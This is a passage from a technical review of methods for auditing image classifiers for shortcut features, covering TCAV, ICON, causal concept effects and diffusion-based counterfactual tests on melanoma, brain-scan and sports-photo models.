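| None (control group) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who saw TCAV scores and were warned about possible signals gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. The TCAV group without the warning gave it a median of 3, compared with 4 in the control group, so they were less enthusiastic about the model but did not reject it.

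The warning may also have made people more cautious in general. With TCAV, it lowered the median rating from 4 to 3 for the normal model and from 3 to 2 for the spurious one, so the gap between the models stayed at one point. General caution does not fully explain the results, because the control group's median rating for the spurious model was 4 with or without the warning. But medians in whole points are too coarse to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the scores.

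The participants also differed from the engineer in the example. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 of the 200 said they had no familiarity with the field. A specialist with time to investigate might do better, or might be more confident in a list of concepts that all looked medically sensible.

### A classifier in place of the human reader

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that some post-hoc explanations may be effective. They objected that Adebayo and colleagues' measures use different units for different kinds of explanation and have no common baseline for guessing. They also found that heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heat maps.

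Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The second classifier learned to distinguish the two groups using explanations from 70 networks in each. The Explainer Divergence Score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so guessing would score about 0.5.

The researchers tested this on two collections of computer-generated shapes, one flat (dSprites) and one three-dimensional (3dshapes). The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture.

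| Shapes and signal | Heat maps | Influential training pictures | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every method scored above 0.5, so the explanations contained some information about the networks' reliance on the planted signal. The concept method was the weakest in five of the six tests. On pictures without the signal, which matter most when the auditor does not suspect anything, the concept method's accuracy was only 0.53 to 0.65.

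Cardozo and colleagues used Concept Model Extraction as their concept method, not TCAV. It predicts the value of each concept from a network's activations, so it measures whether the network encodes a concept, not whether the network relies on it. The concepts seem to have included the planted signal, since the researchers expected the method to detect it more easily in the spurious networks. If so, the result does not show what an auditor could learn from a concept list that omits the signal.

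The signal was in effect known to the second classifier too, because it had learned from 70 networks that relied on, say, the stripe and then had to recognise 30 more that relied on the same stripe. A stricter test would train it on networks that rely on the stripe and test it on networks that rely on the square. An auditor with a single suspect model has no labelled collection of similar models to train such a classifier on. Cardozo and colleagues say that the information is often invisible to people, so their result is compatible with the failures in the study of 200 participants.

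### Longer concept lists

The largest network that Adebayo and colleagues tested was ResNet-50, a design from 2015. Some later experiments use the same network but test each concept with much less effort, so an auditor can try thousands. In *TextCAVs*, Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) create concept vectors from written descriptions instead of example pictures. They use a second model, trained to match pictures with text, and train a simple conversion from its activations to those of the network under test.

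The researchers tried this on a ResNet-50 trained on about 369,000 chest X-rays. To plant a correlation, they removed from the training data all patients who had a partly collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with this diagnosis also had a device. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how strongly each raised the logit for a collapsed lung. Of the top 50 sentences, 44 mentioned devices and 2 were about the diagnosis itself, compared with 13 and 28 for a network trained on the original data.

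This comes closer to detecting an unknown correlation, because nobody had to suspect the devices in advance. But the list had to mention them, and radiologists often describe tubes and pacemakers in their reports. They have little reason to mention a hospital tag in the corner of the image, so the same 5,000 sentences might well miss Adebayo and colleagues' signal. The 13 sentences for the ordinary network also show that an auditor without a second network for comparison would have to decide how many mentions of devices are too many.

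Nicolson and colleagues also entered a competition to find faults the organisers had planted in ImageNet classifiers. Their method came third, and they used it to identify all four faults the organisers had kept secret. This suggests that an auditor who can quickly test one idea after another can sometimes find a signal they didn't know about beforehand.

Piratla and colleagues used a list of 2,020 words to look for known spurious features in an ImageNet classifier, such as doors in pictures of doormats. Their method ranked the known feature among the top 50 words for 36 of 40 classes, and among the top 10 for 25. But the words came from notes by people who had already examined ImageNet for spurious features, so the list probably included the features the method was meant to find. The researchers did not measure how many of the other highly ranked words were false positives.

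Other systems propose the concepts themselves, but their prior assumptions can still limit what they find. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested an AI agent on 130 classifiers made to rely on particular visual attributes. The agent did worse when the association was unusual, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), an automated method clearly described three of the four planted sounds that classifiers had learned as shortcuts, but described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound.

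## Artefacts a model never saw: false alarms from the audit data

An audit can also report a shortcut that the model does not have, if the audit pictures contain a correlation that the training pictures did not. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues demonstrate this by auditing a skin-lesion classifier for an artefact that was absent from its training pictures. They also propose a method, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), meant to avoid the error.

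### A microscope lens on the melanomas

The researchers used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions in nine diagnostic classes, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They removed the 795 pictures that showed a microscope lens and fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on 80% of the rest. Then they added an artificial lens to 10% of the melanoma pictures in the test set, then to 20%, and so on up to 90%. This raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the audit data from 0.30 to 0.94 without changing the network.

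A second test used a network trained on data in which 40% of the melanoma pictures contained the lens. The researchers added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to a growing share of the audit pictures that contained the lens. This raised the correlation between the two artefacts from 0.32 to 0.95.

They compared ICON with a linear probe and two versions of TCAV. One version takes the CAV from a linear classifier, and the other uses the difference between the average activations with and without the artefact. To compare the methods, they expressed each score as a share of the total for 18 items, the nine diagnoses and nine artefacts. These are the results for the network's last two layers:

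| Method | Lens | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | rose with the correlation, up to 12% | rose with the correlation |
| TCAV, linear classifier | high, with no steady trend | between 0.5% and 11% |
| TCAV, difference of averages | high, with no steady trend | about 9% |
| ICON | below 1% | below 1% |

If all 18 items had equal scores, each would get about 5.6%, so the timestamp's 9% is less alarming than it looks. The TCAV figures may also partly reflect saturation, because scores from layers near the output tend towards 0 or 1 whatever the audit data contain, and the researchers rescaled the scores so that both values count as full importance.

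Rane and colleagues treat the correct answer as zero because the networks never saw these artefacts in training. But an unfamiliar object can still change a prediction, for example by covering part of the lesion. Running the network on the same melanomas with and without the lens would measure any such effect directly. ICON's low score at a correlation of 0.30 is some evidence that the effect was small, because at that level the lens and the diagnosis share little variance.

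### Why the other scores were high

A concept's score partly reflects whatever accompanies the concept in the audit pictures. Suppose that 15% of the pictures are melanomas, which roughly fits the reported correlations, that only melanomas have a lens, and that the network recognises every melanoma but ignores the lens. If 90% of the melanomas have a lens, a probe that answers "lens" for every melanoma and "no lens" otherwise is right for 98.5% of the pictures, compared with 86.5% for a probe that always answers "no lens". If only 10% of the melanomas have one, the two figures are reversed, because the diagnosis is much less useful for guessing whether a lens is present. The probe's score therefore rises with the correlation, even though the network has not changed.

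The CAVs have a different problem because the researchers added the lens only to melanomas. Every picture with a lens therefore shows a melanoma, even when the correlation is 0.30. Among the pictures without a lens, about 14% are melanomas in the first version of the audit data and 2% in the last. Even in the first version, then, the "lens" vector separates melanomas from mostly other lesions, and a step along it should raise the melanoma logit. This would explain why the TCAV scores were already high at the lowest correlation.

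One remedy is to take the concept and comparison pictures from the same class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says this is usually necessary, because the vector otherwise mixes the artefact with the features that really indicate the class. For the lens, an auditor would compare melanomas with a lens to melanomas without one. For the timestamp, the pictures in both sets would also need to contain the lens. Rane and colleagues instead used all the pictures with and without each artefact, so their comparison does not show how ICON would do against a CAV built from a single class.

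*Representation Is Not Reliance* reports a related result. An automated method found visual patterns in a model trained on biased data, and the same patterns remained separable in a second model trained without the bias. They became predictive again when the researchers restored the shortcut to the data.

### How ICON divides up a layer

ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations goes with each concept, after allowing for the other concepts and the outcome, which is the label that the network predicts. The calculation has five steps:

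1. Label every audit picture for every concept and for the outcome, and record the layer's activations. Rescale all of these to the same mean and spread.
2. Find a weighted mixture of the labels and a weighted mixture of the layer's units that vary together as strongly as possible. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair of mixtures accounts for and look for another pair in the remainder. Stop when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between labels and activations.
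4. Within each pair, rank the labels by the size of their weights. Give the first label all the variance it can explain in the mixture of units, and give each later label only what it adds.
5. Add up each label's variance over all the pairs and divide by the layer's total variance. The remainder is the unexplained share.

The shares always add up to 1, so an auditor can compare one layer with another.

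As an example with invented numbers, consider a network that ignores the lens and whose melanoma logit has a correlation of 0.80 with the diagnosis. If the lens and the diagnosis have a correlation of 0.94, the logit's correlation with the lens is 0.80 × 0.94, or 0.752. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one label explains by itself:

| Label | Share when measured alone | Share in ICON |
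|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 64% | 64% |
| Lens | 57% | 0% |
| Unexplained | – | 36% |

The lens looks almost as important as the diagnosis when measured alone. In ICON, the diagnosis comes first because its weight is larger, and the lens then adds nothing.

### Networks that do use the lens

A method that always gave artefacts a score of zero would also pass the first two tests. Rane and colleagues therefore trained nine more networks, with the lens on 10% to 90% of the melanomas in the training pictures. They audited all ten networks on the same pictures, in which 10% of the melanomas had a lens. The share that ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0% in the original network to 43% in the one trained with the most lenses.

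To measure how much these networks relied on the lens, the researchers compared each one's accuracy on test pictures with and without inserted lenses. The difference rose from 0.2 to 7.0 percentage points. This understates the effect, because the measure averages accuracy over all classes and only the melanoma pictures had changed. A 7-point fall in the average means that accuracy on melanomas was about 60 percentage points lower without the lenses.

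Both the original network and the one trained with lenses on 40% of its melanomas encoded the lens in their early layers. In the original network, this encoding had largely disappeared by the fourth layer before the output, while in the other it remained through to the logits. An auditor who looked only at an early layer could not have told which network relied on the lens.

The 43% excludes the unexplained share, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer examined. At the output, it was about 55% for the original network and 42% for the one trained with lenses on 40% of its melanomas. The unexplained share was high even in the network without the planted shortcut, although a high share is supposed to indicate that the concept list is incomplete.

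### A simulation with known answers

The researchers also used ToyBrains, a program that draws small pictures of coloured shapes, to create data in which they knew each concept's true importance. Only 15 of the 100 concepts affected the pictures. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, although 60 of them correlated with one of the 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and gave each audit method 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts.

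A concept's true importance is the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing that concept. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is a perfect estimate and 1 is completely wrong.

| Layer | ICON's error | Lowest error among seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
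| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

An error of 0.22 means that ICON still assigned 22% of the importance to the wrong concepts. The best alternative in all three layers was a standard regression measure, rather than a probe or a CAV. That measure did slightly better than ICON at the output, where a layer's variance is most informative about the prediction, but ICON did better in the hidden layers and with small samples. In the layer before the output, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 pictures, while the next-best method needed about 5,000 to match it.

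ICON was much less affected by correlated concepts than the linear probe was. The linear probe gave irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance when their correlation with a real cause was 0.6 as when it was zero. ICON gave them at most 1.2 times as much.

However, the simulation suits ICON's rule of giving shared variance to the stronger concept. The features that affect the pictures were sampled independently of one another. When a concept that affected the pictures overlapped with one that did not, the rule was usually correct. The simulation did not test what happens when a network relies on two features that usually occur together.

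### Binge drinking and sex in brain scans

Rane and colleagues then audited two models without knowing which features either one actually relied on. The first model used brain scans of middle-aged and older participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to distinguish people who reported binge drinking at least weekly from people who reported never doing so. It was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which might suggest that heavy drinking leaves a faint but visible trace in the brain.

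The researchers audited the model with 30 concepts, including age, sex, income, mental health and scanner position. ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the output to sex, more than to any other concept. Once ICON had accounted for sex, drinking explained almost no additional variance. The linear probe ranked sex highly but also gave importance to drinking, body mass index and a history of addiction, so an auditor could not tell from the probe whether the model had found a real sign of drinking.

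The correlation between sex and binge drinking in this sample was about 0.23. With groups of almost equal size, a model that recognised only a person's sex, and labelled everyone of the heavier-drinking sex a binge drinker, would be right about 61.5% of the time. Sex alone could therefore explain all of the model's apparent success.

As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%. The test group had about 1,200 people, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a weak signal unrelated to sex may remain. Because this was a new network, the check shows how useful the correlation was for training but does not measure how much the original network relied on sex. To measure that, the researchers could test whether the original network still gives binge drinkers higher scores than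 non-drinkers of the same sex, which a network that relied only on sex would not do.

A second type of network reached 61.2% on the original sample, and ICON attributed 46% of its output to sex. This suggests that the shortcut comes from the data and not from one network design.

### Two checks on a brain-age model

The second model estimated people's ages from brain scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the gap between estimated and actual age indicates how quickly a disease is ageing the brain. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts on the list. The linear probe ranked age first, employment status second and sex third.

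Rane and colleagues tested the five highest-ranked concepts from each method, excluding age. Two concepts were on both lists, so there were eight in all. For each concept, they first selected test participants so that the concept no longer correlated with age, and measured whether the model's error changed. They then tested whether the prediction still depended on the concept after accounting for age and the other seven, counting a p-value below about 0.006 as significant.

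| Concept | ICON share | Probe score | Change in error (years) | p-value in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.4% | 0.001 | no test possible | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
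| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | no test possible | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant, and the largest was about 25 days. The second test found a dependence for ICON's top three concepts but for none of the concepts that only the probe ranked highly. This supports ICON, but the match is less exact than it looks because blood pressure missed the threshold by only about 0.0003.

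The methods disagreed most about employment status, where the evidence is also weakest. The first test was impossible because the youngest age groups contained no retired people, so only the second could be used. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) explains that tests of this kind can find a dependence only under certain assumptions. The version used here predicts both the model's output and the concept from the other variables, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. This test could miss a concept that raised the estimated age for some people and lowered it equally for others.

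About 22% of the variance in the brain-age output was unexplained. Some of it could come from a shortcut missing from the list, from noise, or from the accelerated ageing that researchers want to detect. ICON does not distinguish between these.

### When ICON can miss a shortcut

The rule that protects ICON from false alarms can also hide real reliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's melanoma logit is

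0.45 × melanoma + 0.40 × lens + noise

where all the quantities have the same spread and the correlation between melanoma and the lens is 0.94. The network responds almost as strongly to the lens as to the signs of melanoma. ICON would give 68% of the variance to melanoma and 2% to the lens. If the two coefficients were swapped, the lens would get 68% and melanoma 2%. With such a strong correlation, a low score therefore does not show that the network ignores a concept. An auditor can look for this problem in the weights from the second step, which would be almost equal for the two labels.

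A shortcut missing from the list causes a related problem. If the network responded only to the lens and the auditor had not listed it, the audit would attribute part of the lens's effect to the diagnosis. That part is the square of the correlation between the lens and the diagnosis. At a correlation of 0.94, it is 88% of the variance caused by the lens, so only 12% would be unexplained and the network would appear to be diagnosing melanoma. The unexplained share is least useful as a warning when the missing shortcut almost perfectly predicts the label, like a hospital tag that appears on every picture of one class and no others.

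ICON also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. If it does not, some of their variance ends up in the unexplained share, and a concept can get a low score even though the network uses it. For a similar problem in language models, *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) calculates how strong a bias must be before a linear probe's failure to find it is informative. Rane and colleagues do not give such a threshold for ICON.

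ICON also needs more labels than TCAV. An auditor using TCAV can collect a hundred pictures of a concept from anywhere, while ICON requires someone to label a few hundred audit pictures for every concept on the list. Medical studies often already record age, sex and scanner settings, but collections of sports photographs rarely have labels for clothing, venue and skin tone.

The people who invented ICON also designed the comparison, and Rane had helped develop the simulator. They included a strong version of TCAV that one of them, Frederik Pahde, had helped develop. But other choices could have narrowed the gap, such as building CAVs from a single class or fitting the probes differently. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights could read a quantity from a network along directions that failed when the researchers intervened on them. Adding the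 penalty gave directions much closer to the ones that worked.

### Race scores from sports photographs

The lens experiment shows that a concept can get a high score because of a correlation that exists only in the auditor's own pictures. The ping-pong score for race would have this problem if the East Asian concept pictures showed more sport or red clothing than the others.

Schrouff and colleagues reduced the risk in their basketball audit by using players for both sides of the skin-tone comparison, much like the same-class remedy for the lens. They also discarded pictures that mixed several concepts, such as a hoop above a wooden floor. But the two sets of players could still have differed in venue, and the researchers list confounding among the limits of their method.

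An auditor could test this by keeping the network fixed and changing the photographs, as Rane and colleagues did with the lens. One set would show most of the darker-skinned players in arenas and most of the lighter-skinned players in school gyms, another would reverse this, and a third would balance the venues across both groups. If the race score differed much between the three sets, the venue would be contributing to the score.

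ICON could then divide the variance between skin tone, venue, clothing and equipment, provided the pictures were labelled for all four and included enough players of each skin tone in each venue. If almost all the darker-skinned players were in arenas, ICON would assign most of the shared variance to whichever label had the larger weight, and could wrongly suggest that skin tone had no effect.

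## Melanoma classifiers with known targets: testing the audit itself

Even when two features such as skin tone and venue almost always occur together, an auditor can separate their effects by changing one in the image and keeping the other fixed.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how surgical ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 skin lesions with and without violet marker and ran both sets through the classifier. Of the 107 benign lesions, it wrongly flagged 17 without the ink and 58 with it. Because the lesions were the same, this is strong evidence that the classifier relied on the ink. The researchers suggest that ink may have been common on melanomas in the training pictures, but they would have to count how often it appeared there to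 find out.

TCAV shifts an activation only slightly and at one layer, possibly to a value that no photograph would produce, and its result depends on whether the CAV represents ink. Adding ink to the skin avoids both problems because the change is full-sized and passes through the whole network.

### The causal concept effect

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, by Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), formally defines what such an experiment measures. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is a co-author.

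CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for picture I, and E is the average over pictures. The term do(C = 1) means someone makes the concept present and leaves everything else unchanged. Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that do not.

The difference matters when two concepts tend to occur together. Goyal and colleagues imagine a dataset in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that recognises bicycles without using the cars. If half the pictures contain a car and half contain a bicycle, then 90% of the pictures with a car also show a bicycle, compared with 10% of those without. A perfect bicycle classifier would therefore output 0.9 on average for pictures with cars and 0.1 for the others, which makes cars look very important. Editing out the cars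 would not change the classifier's output, so the causal concept effect of cars is zero.

The researchers tested this on pictures of red and green bars, which the classifier had to label as horizontal or vertical. Colour was correlated with orientation to varying degrees, whereas in Schrouff and colleagues' version the two were independent. They measured the true effect of colour by recolouring the bars.

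| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Difference without repainting | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last three networks relied on colour, so their high TCAV scores are not false alarms, but the scores hardly reflect how much that reliance varied. The first network did not use colour and still scored 0.76. In another test, with 90% and 10% red bars and plenty of training data, the network also did not use colour, yet its TCAV score was 1.0.

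Nobody can change a concept this exactly in ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the concept as an input and used it to make pairs of pictures that were supposed to differ only in that concept. They tested it on pictures of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, because they knew the true effect for those pictures. Estimates were within about 0.06 of the true effect when the generator made both pictures from scratch, but when it edited existing pictures, the estimate was 0.35 for a true effect of 0.69.

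A generator can also learn the spurious correlation the auditor wants to remove, and add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that the class has a large effect on its own prediction and that a meaningless random concept has almost none. An estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong, but failing either one suggests an error.

*CEBaB* uses text, so it doesn't need a generator. It had paid workers rewrite restaurant reviews to change only one aspect, such as food quality, and then measured how a model's rating moved. Most explanation methods, including TCAV, predicted these changes less well than a simple baseline that looked up a different review with the desired aspects and compared the model's outputs. Unlike TCAV, the baseline used the direction of the change, which gave it an advantage.

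### Turning up one feature of a skin lesion

Image generators have since become good enough for medical audits. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues generated more benign-looking and more malignant-looking versions of skin pictures for five dermatology classifiers. Dermatologists then described how the versions differed, most often noting darker pigmentation. The researchers could not reliably change most of the features the dermatologists described one at a time. Pink tint was an exception, and they added it by computer to 20,260 pictures. The classifiers' predictions moved in the directions the dermatologists' descriptions implied.

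*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, a November 2026 study by Rahman, Islam and colleagues, attempts to change single clinical features. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. The model has seven inputs, or knobs, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use. They include the network of pigment lines, visible blood vessels, and a blue-white veil over the lesion. The audit works as follows:

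1. Take the seven feature values of a real skin picture and a fixed sample of noise.
2. Set one knob to 0 and generate a picture, then raise the knob in steps to 1, keeping the noise, the other six knobs and the target colour the same.
3. Run the pictures through the classifier and record the change in the melanoma logit between the first and the last.
4. Repeat this for 64 such series and average the changes.

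The researchers ran the audit from four starting points: real benign lesions, real melanomas, and an artificial prototype of each.

The generator's colours had to be corrected before it could be used. About 80% of its prototype pictures had colours outside the normal range for real pictures, because the average colour of the noise carried over into them. Adjusting the noise cut that share to between 7% and 13%.

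### Controls that failed and controls that passed

To test whether the audit gives correct answers, Rahman and colleagues trained control classifiers, each to detect one known feature, its target. Before the first run, they wrote down a rule that the target's knob had to have the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points.

The audit failed this rule on one control, which had been trained to separate the quarter of pictures with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest. The veil knob did not come first from any starting point. The scores came from another model, which gave only 41 of 33,126 pictures a veil score of 0.5 or more, so most of the "high" quarter probably had no veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in blood vessels, so the control had probably learned to detect vessels, among other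 things. The audit results fit this explanation, since the vessel knob raised the logit by 4.9 and the veil knob by 1.2. TCAV passed the same control, but only because the researchers had chosen its concept pictures using the same poor scores.

The researchers then built better controls by pairing each picture that scored high on the target with one that scored low on it but had the same diagnosis and similar scores on the other six features. Within these pairs, the target differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations on average, and no other feature differed by more than 0.158. They did this for four features and trained four networks on each, three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer, which has a different design.

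| Method | Matched controls whose target it found | Agreement between training seeds | Agreement between different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-changing audit | 16 of 16 | 0.883 | 0.717 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 | 0.318 | 0.072 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.209 | 0.252 |
| Linear formula fitted to real pictures | 16 of 16 | 0.976 | 0.647 |

The agreement columns compare how a method ranks the concepts for two networks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two networks that differ only in their training seed, which sets the random choices made in training, should rely on roughly the same features, but TCAV ranked the concepts quite differently for them. Some of the image-changing audit's better agreement may come from the generator, because every classifier was given the same generated pictures, and a generator control that changes a picture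 a lot is likely to change any classifier's output.

The 16 successes are also closer to four, since the four networks for each feature learned from the same pairs.

TCAV found the target in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50s and in none of the four transformers. It may have missed the target in the transformers partly because the researchers averaged activations over all 197 positions. The standard version of this network makes its prediction from only one of those positions after the last block.

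Captum's version ran with default settings at a layer close to the output, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, as expected from the constant gradient there. The researchers also found a bug that made version 0.9.0 report an accuracy of about 50% for CAVs even when the two sets of pictures were perfectly separable. The bug did not affect the TCAV scores, but an auditor who used accuracy to discard meaningless CAVs would have discarded good ones too.

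The last method in the table predicts the logit from the concept scores of real pictures, without editing them. It also found every target, but it disagreed with the image-changing audit about the actual melanoma classifiers. For regression structures, which are scar-like areas where part of a lesion has faded, it gave a negative effect in all six of the main classifiers, while the audit gave a positive one in all six. A method can pass the controls and still be wrong about the real models because matching removes most of the correlations that would mislead it, while ordinary training data still contains them. A perfect score on matched controls is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle correlated features.

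A single model had scored the pictures for both the generator and the controls, so the two could share its mistakes. The researchers repeated the test with scores from a second model, and the audit found the target in 12 of 12 controls for three of the features. The result for regression structures remains unconfirmed because they gave only 37 training pairs, fewer than the minimum of 50. Both models had learned from the same expert-labelled pictures, so they may still share some errors.

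Matched controls also fix only which features determine the labels, not which features influence the model's prediction. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) draws this distinction. For example, a pigmentation control could rely on an unmeasured feature that accompanies pigmentation.

### Knobs that change more than one feature

The knobs changed more than one feature at a time. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2. Veil is rare, so its standard deviation is probably small and the visible change may have been modest. The researchers' check only required each knob to raise its own feature more than any other knob did. The pigmentation knob passed, but three of the seven knobs failed.

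The sampling method may contribute. Rahman and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates whatever the inputs specify. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that it also amplifies features that nobody meant to change.

In a later analysis, the researchers estimated how much each measured change contributed to the classifiers' response. Veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the pigmentation knob's effect, while the picture's overall colour contributed about as much as pigmentation did. For blood vessels, side effects partly cancelled the response, so the audit probably understated their importance. But all the measured changes together explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the logit, so features that nobody measured could account for much of the rest.

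*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that a generated picture may reflect the generator's biases more than the classifier's decision boundary. The generated pictures here seem to lack much of what the classifiers normally use. Given one real melanoma and one real benign lesion, the main melanoma classifiers gave the melanoma the higher score 87% to 91% of the time. With generated pictures, they did so only 63% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

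### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

An audit should also report no spurious correlations when none exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It lists several explanation methods that produce plausible results for networks with random weights, and argues for testing every finding against such networks.

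Rahman and colleagues used a similar control, a classifier trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. Its largest response was only 2.3% of the typical response of the real melanoma classifiers, well below the 25% limit they had set. But its logits hardly varied from picture to picture. When the researchers divided each classifier's responses by the spread of its logits, the figure rose to 47%.

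They then trained 17 more networks. Across all 18, 13% of the audit's tests were positive and significant, whereas a two-sided error rate of 5% should give at most about 2.5%. The significance test checks whether a response is consistent across generated pictures, and a network that has learned nonsense can still respond consistently to a darker lesion. The rule used for the matched controls would have accepted four of the 18 networks as pigmentation detectors.

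A better measure takes the size of the response into account:

margin = (effect of the target knob − largest effect of any other knob) ÷ standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real pictures

With both sets of controls included, this measure separated all 8 pigment-network controls, all 8 vessel controls and 7 of the 8 pigmentation controls from every shuffled-label network. The four regression-structure controls had margins between −0.06 and 0.04, so their passes under the original rule meant little. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs a fresh test. They did not run TCAV on the 17 later networks, so nobody knows how its false-alarm rate compares.

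The finding about pigmentation had the strongest support. Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma logit in all 15 classifiers trained on the main collection, by 3.12 on average, enough to raise a predicted probability of 5% to about 54%. It also raised the logit in all six classifiers trained on a different collection. Relative to the spread of their logits, the six main classifiers responded about four times as strongly as the shuffled-label networks. Dermatologists also associate darker pigmentation with melanoma, so this reliance is not obviously a shortcut. Overall colour is more likely to be a shortcut, because it can vary with the lighting or the camera. Changing only the target colour moved the logit by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

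Rejecting meaningless models is not enough to validate an explanation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examined features extracted from language models, each labelled with the word it seemed to respond to. The labelling test rejected all 16 fake features. Yet among the features that passed, removing one specifically harmed the prediction of its word in only 45% of cases, compared with 0.5% for matched controls.

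### Controls for the ping-pong question

To test whether an audit can separate perceived race from red clothing, researchers could train two sets of control classifiers. The first would learn to predict whether viewers perceive a person as East Asian, using pairs of photographs matched for shirt colour, sport, venue, age and gender. The second would learn to detect red shirts, using pairs matched for perceived race. A sound audit should rank perceived race top for the first set and red shirts top for the second. Each set should include classifiers trained on different photographs, because retraining on the same pairs adds little. Different viewers should also relabel the people to check that the pairs are still balanced by their judgement.

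Matched pairs would make the test too easy, so the researchers should train some control networks on photographs in which, say, 90% of the East Asian people and 10% of the others wear red shirts. They could measure how much each of these networks relies on shirt colour by recolouring the shirts, much as Goyal and colleagues repainted the bars.

In the melanoma study, the shuffled-label networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which could already contain the association in question here. For this test, researchers should instead train the networks from scratch on ImageNet, after shuffling labels only among the ball-sport classes. The networks would still learn about people and clothes, but their "ping-pong ball" logit would have no special connection with table tennis. With 19 such networks, a response larger than all of theirs would occur by chance 1 time in 20; with 99 networks,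 it would occur 1 time in 100.

The audit itself would use an image editor to change only the face in each photograph. This would give a closer comparison than Stock and Cisse's pairs of separate photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this by instructing the editor to keep the clothing, pose, expression and background. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) restricts its edits to regions such as the face and hands. People should still check the results, as five annotators did for the edited portraits in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026).

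The researchers would make three edited versions of each photograph: one with a face from another perceived group, one with a different face from the same group, and one with a shirt of another colour. The same-group version would show how much editing the face alone moves the "ping-pong ball" logit. If changing the group moved the logit no more than that, but changing a red shirt to blue clearly lowered it, the network would be relying on the shirt.

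## Blond hair and gender in CelebA: finding correlations nobody named

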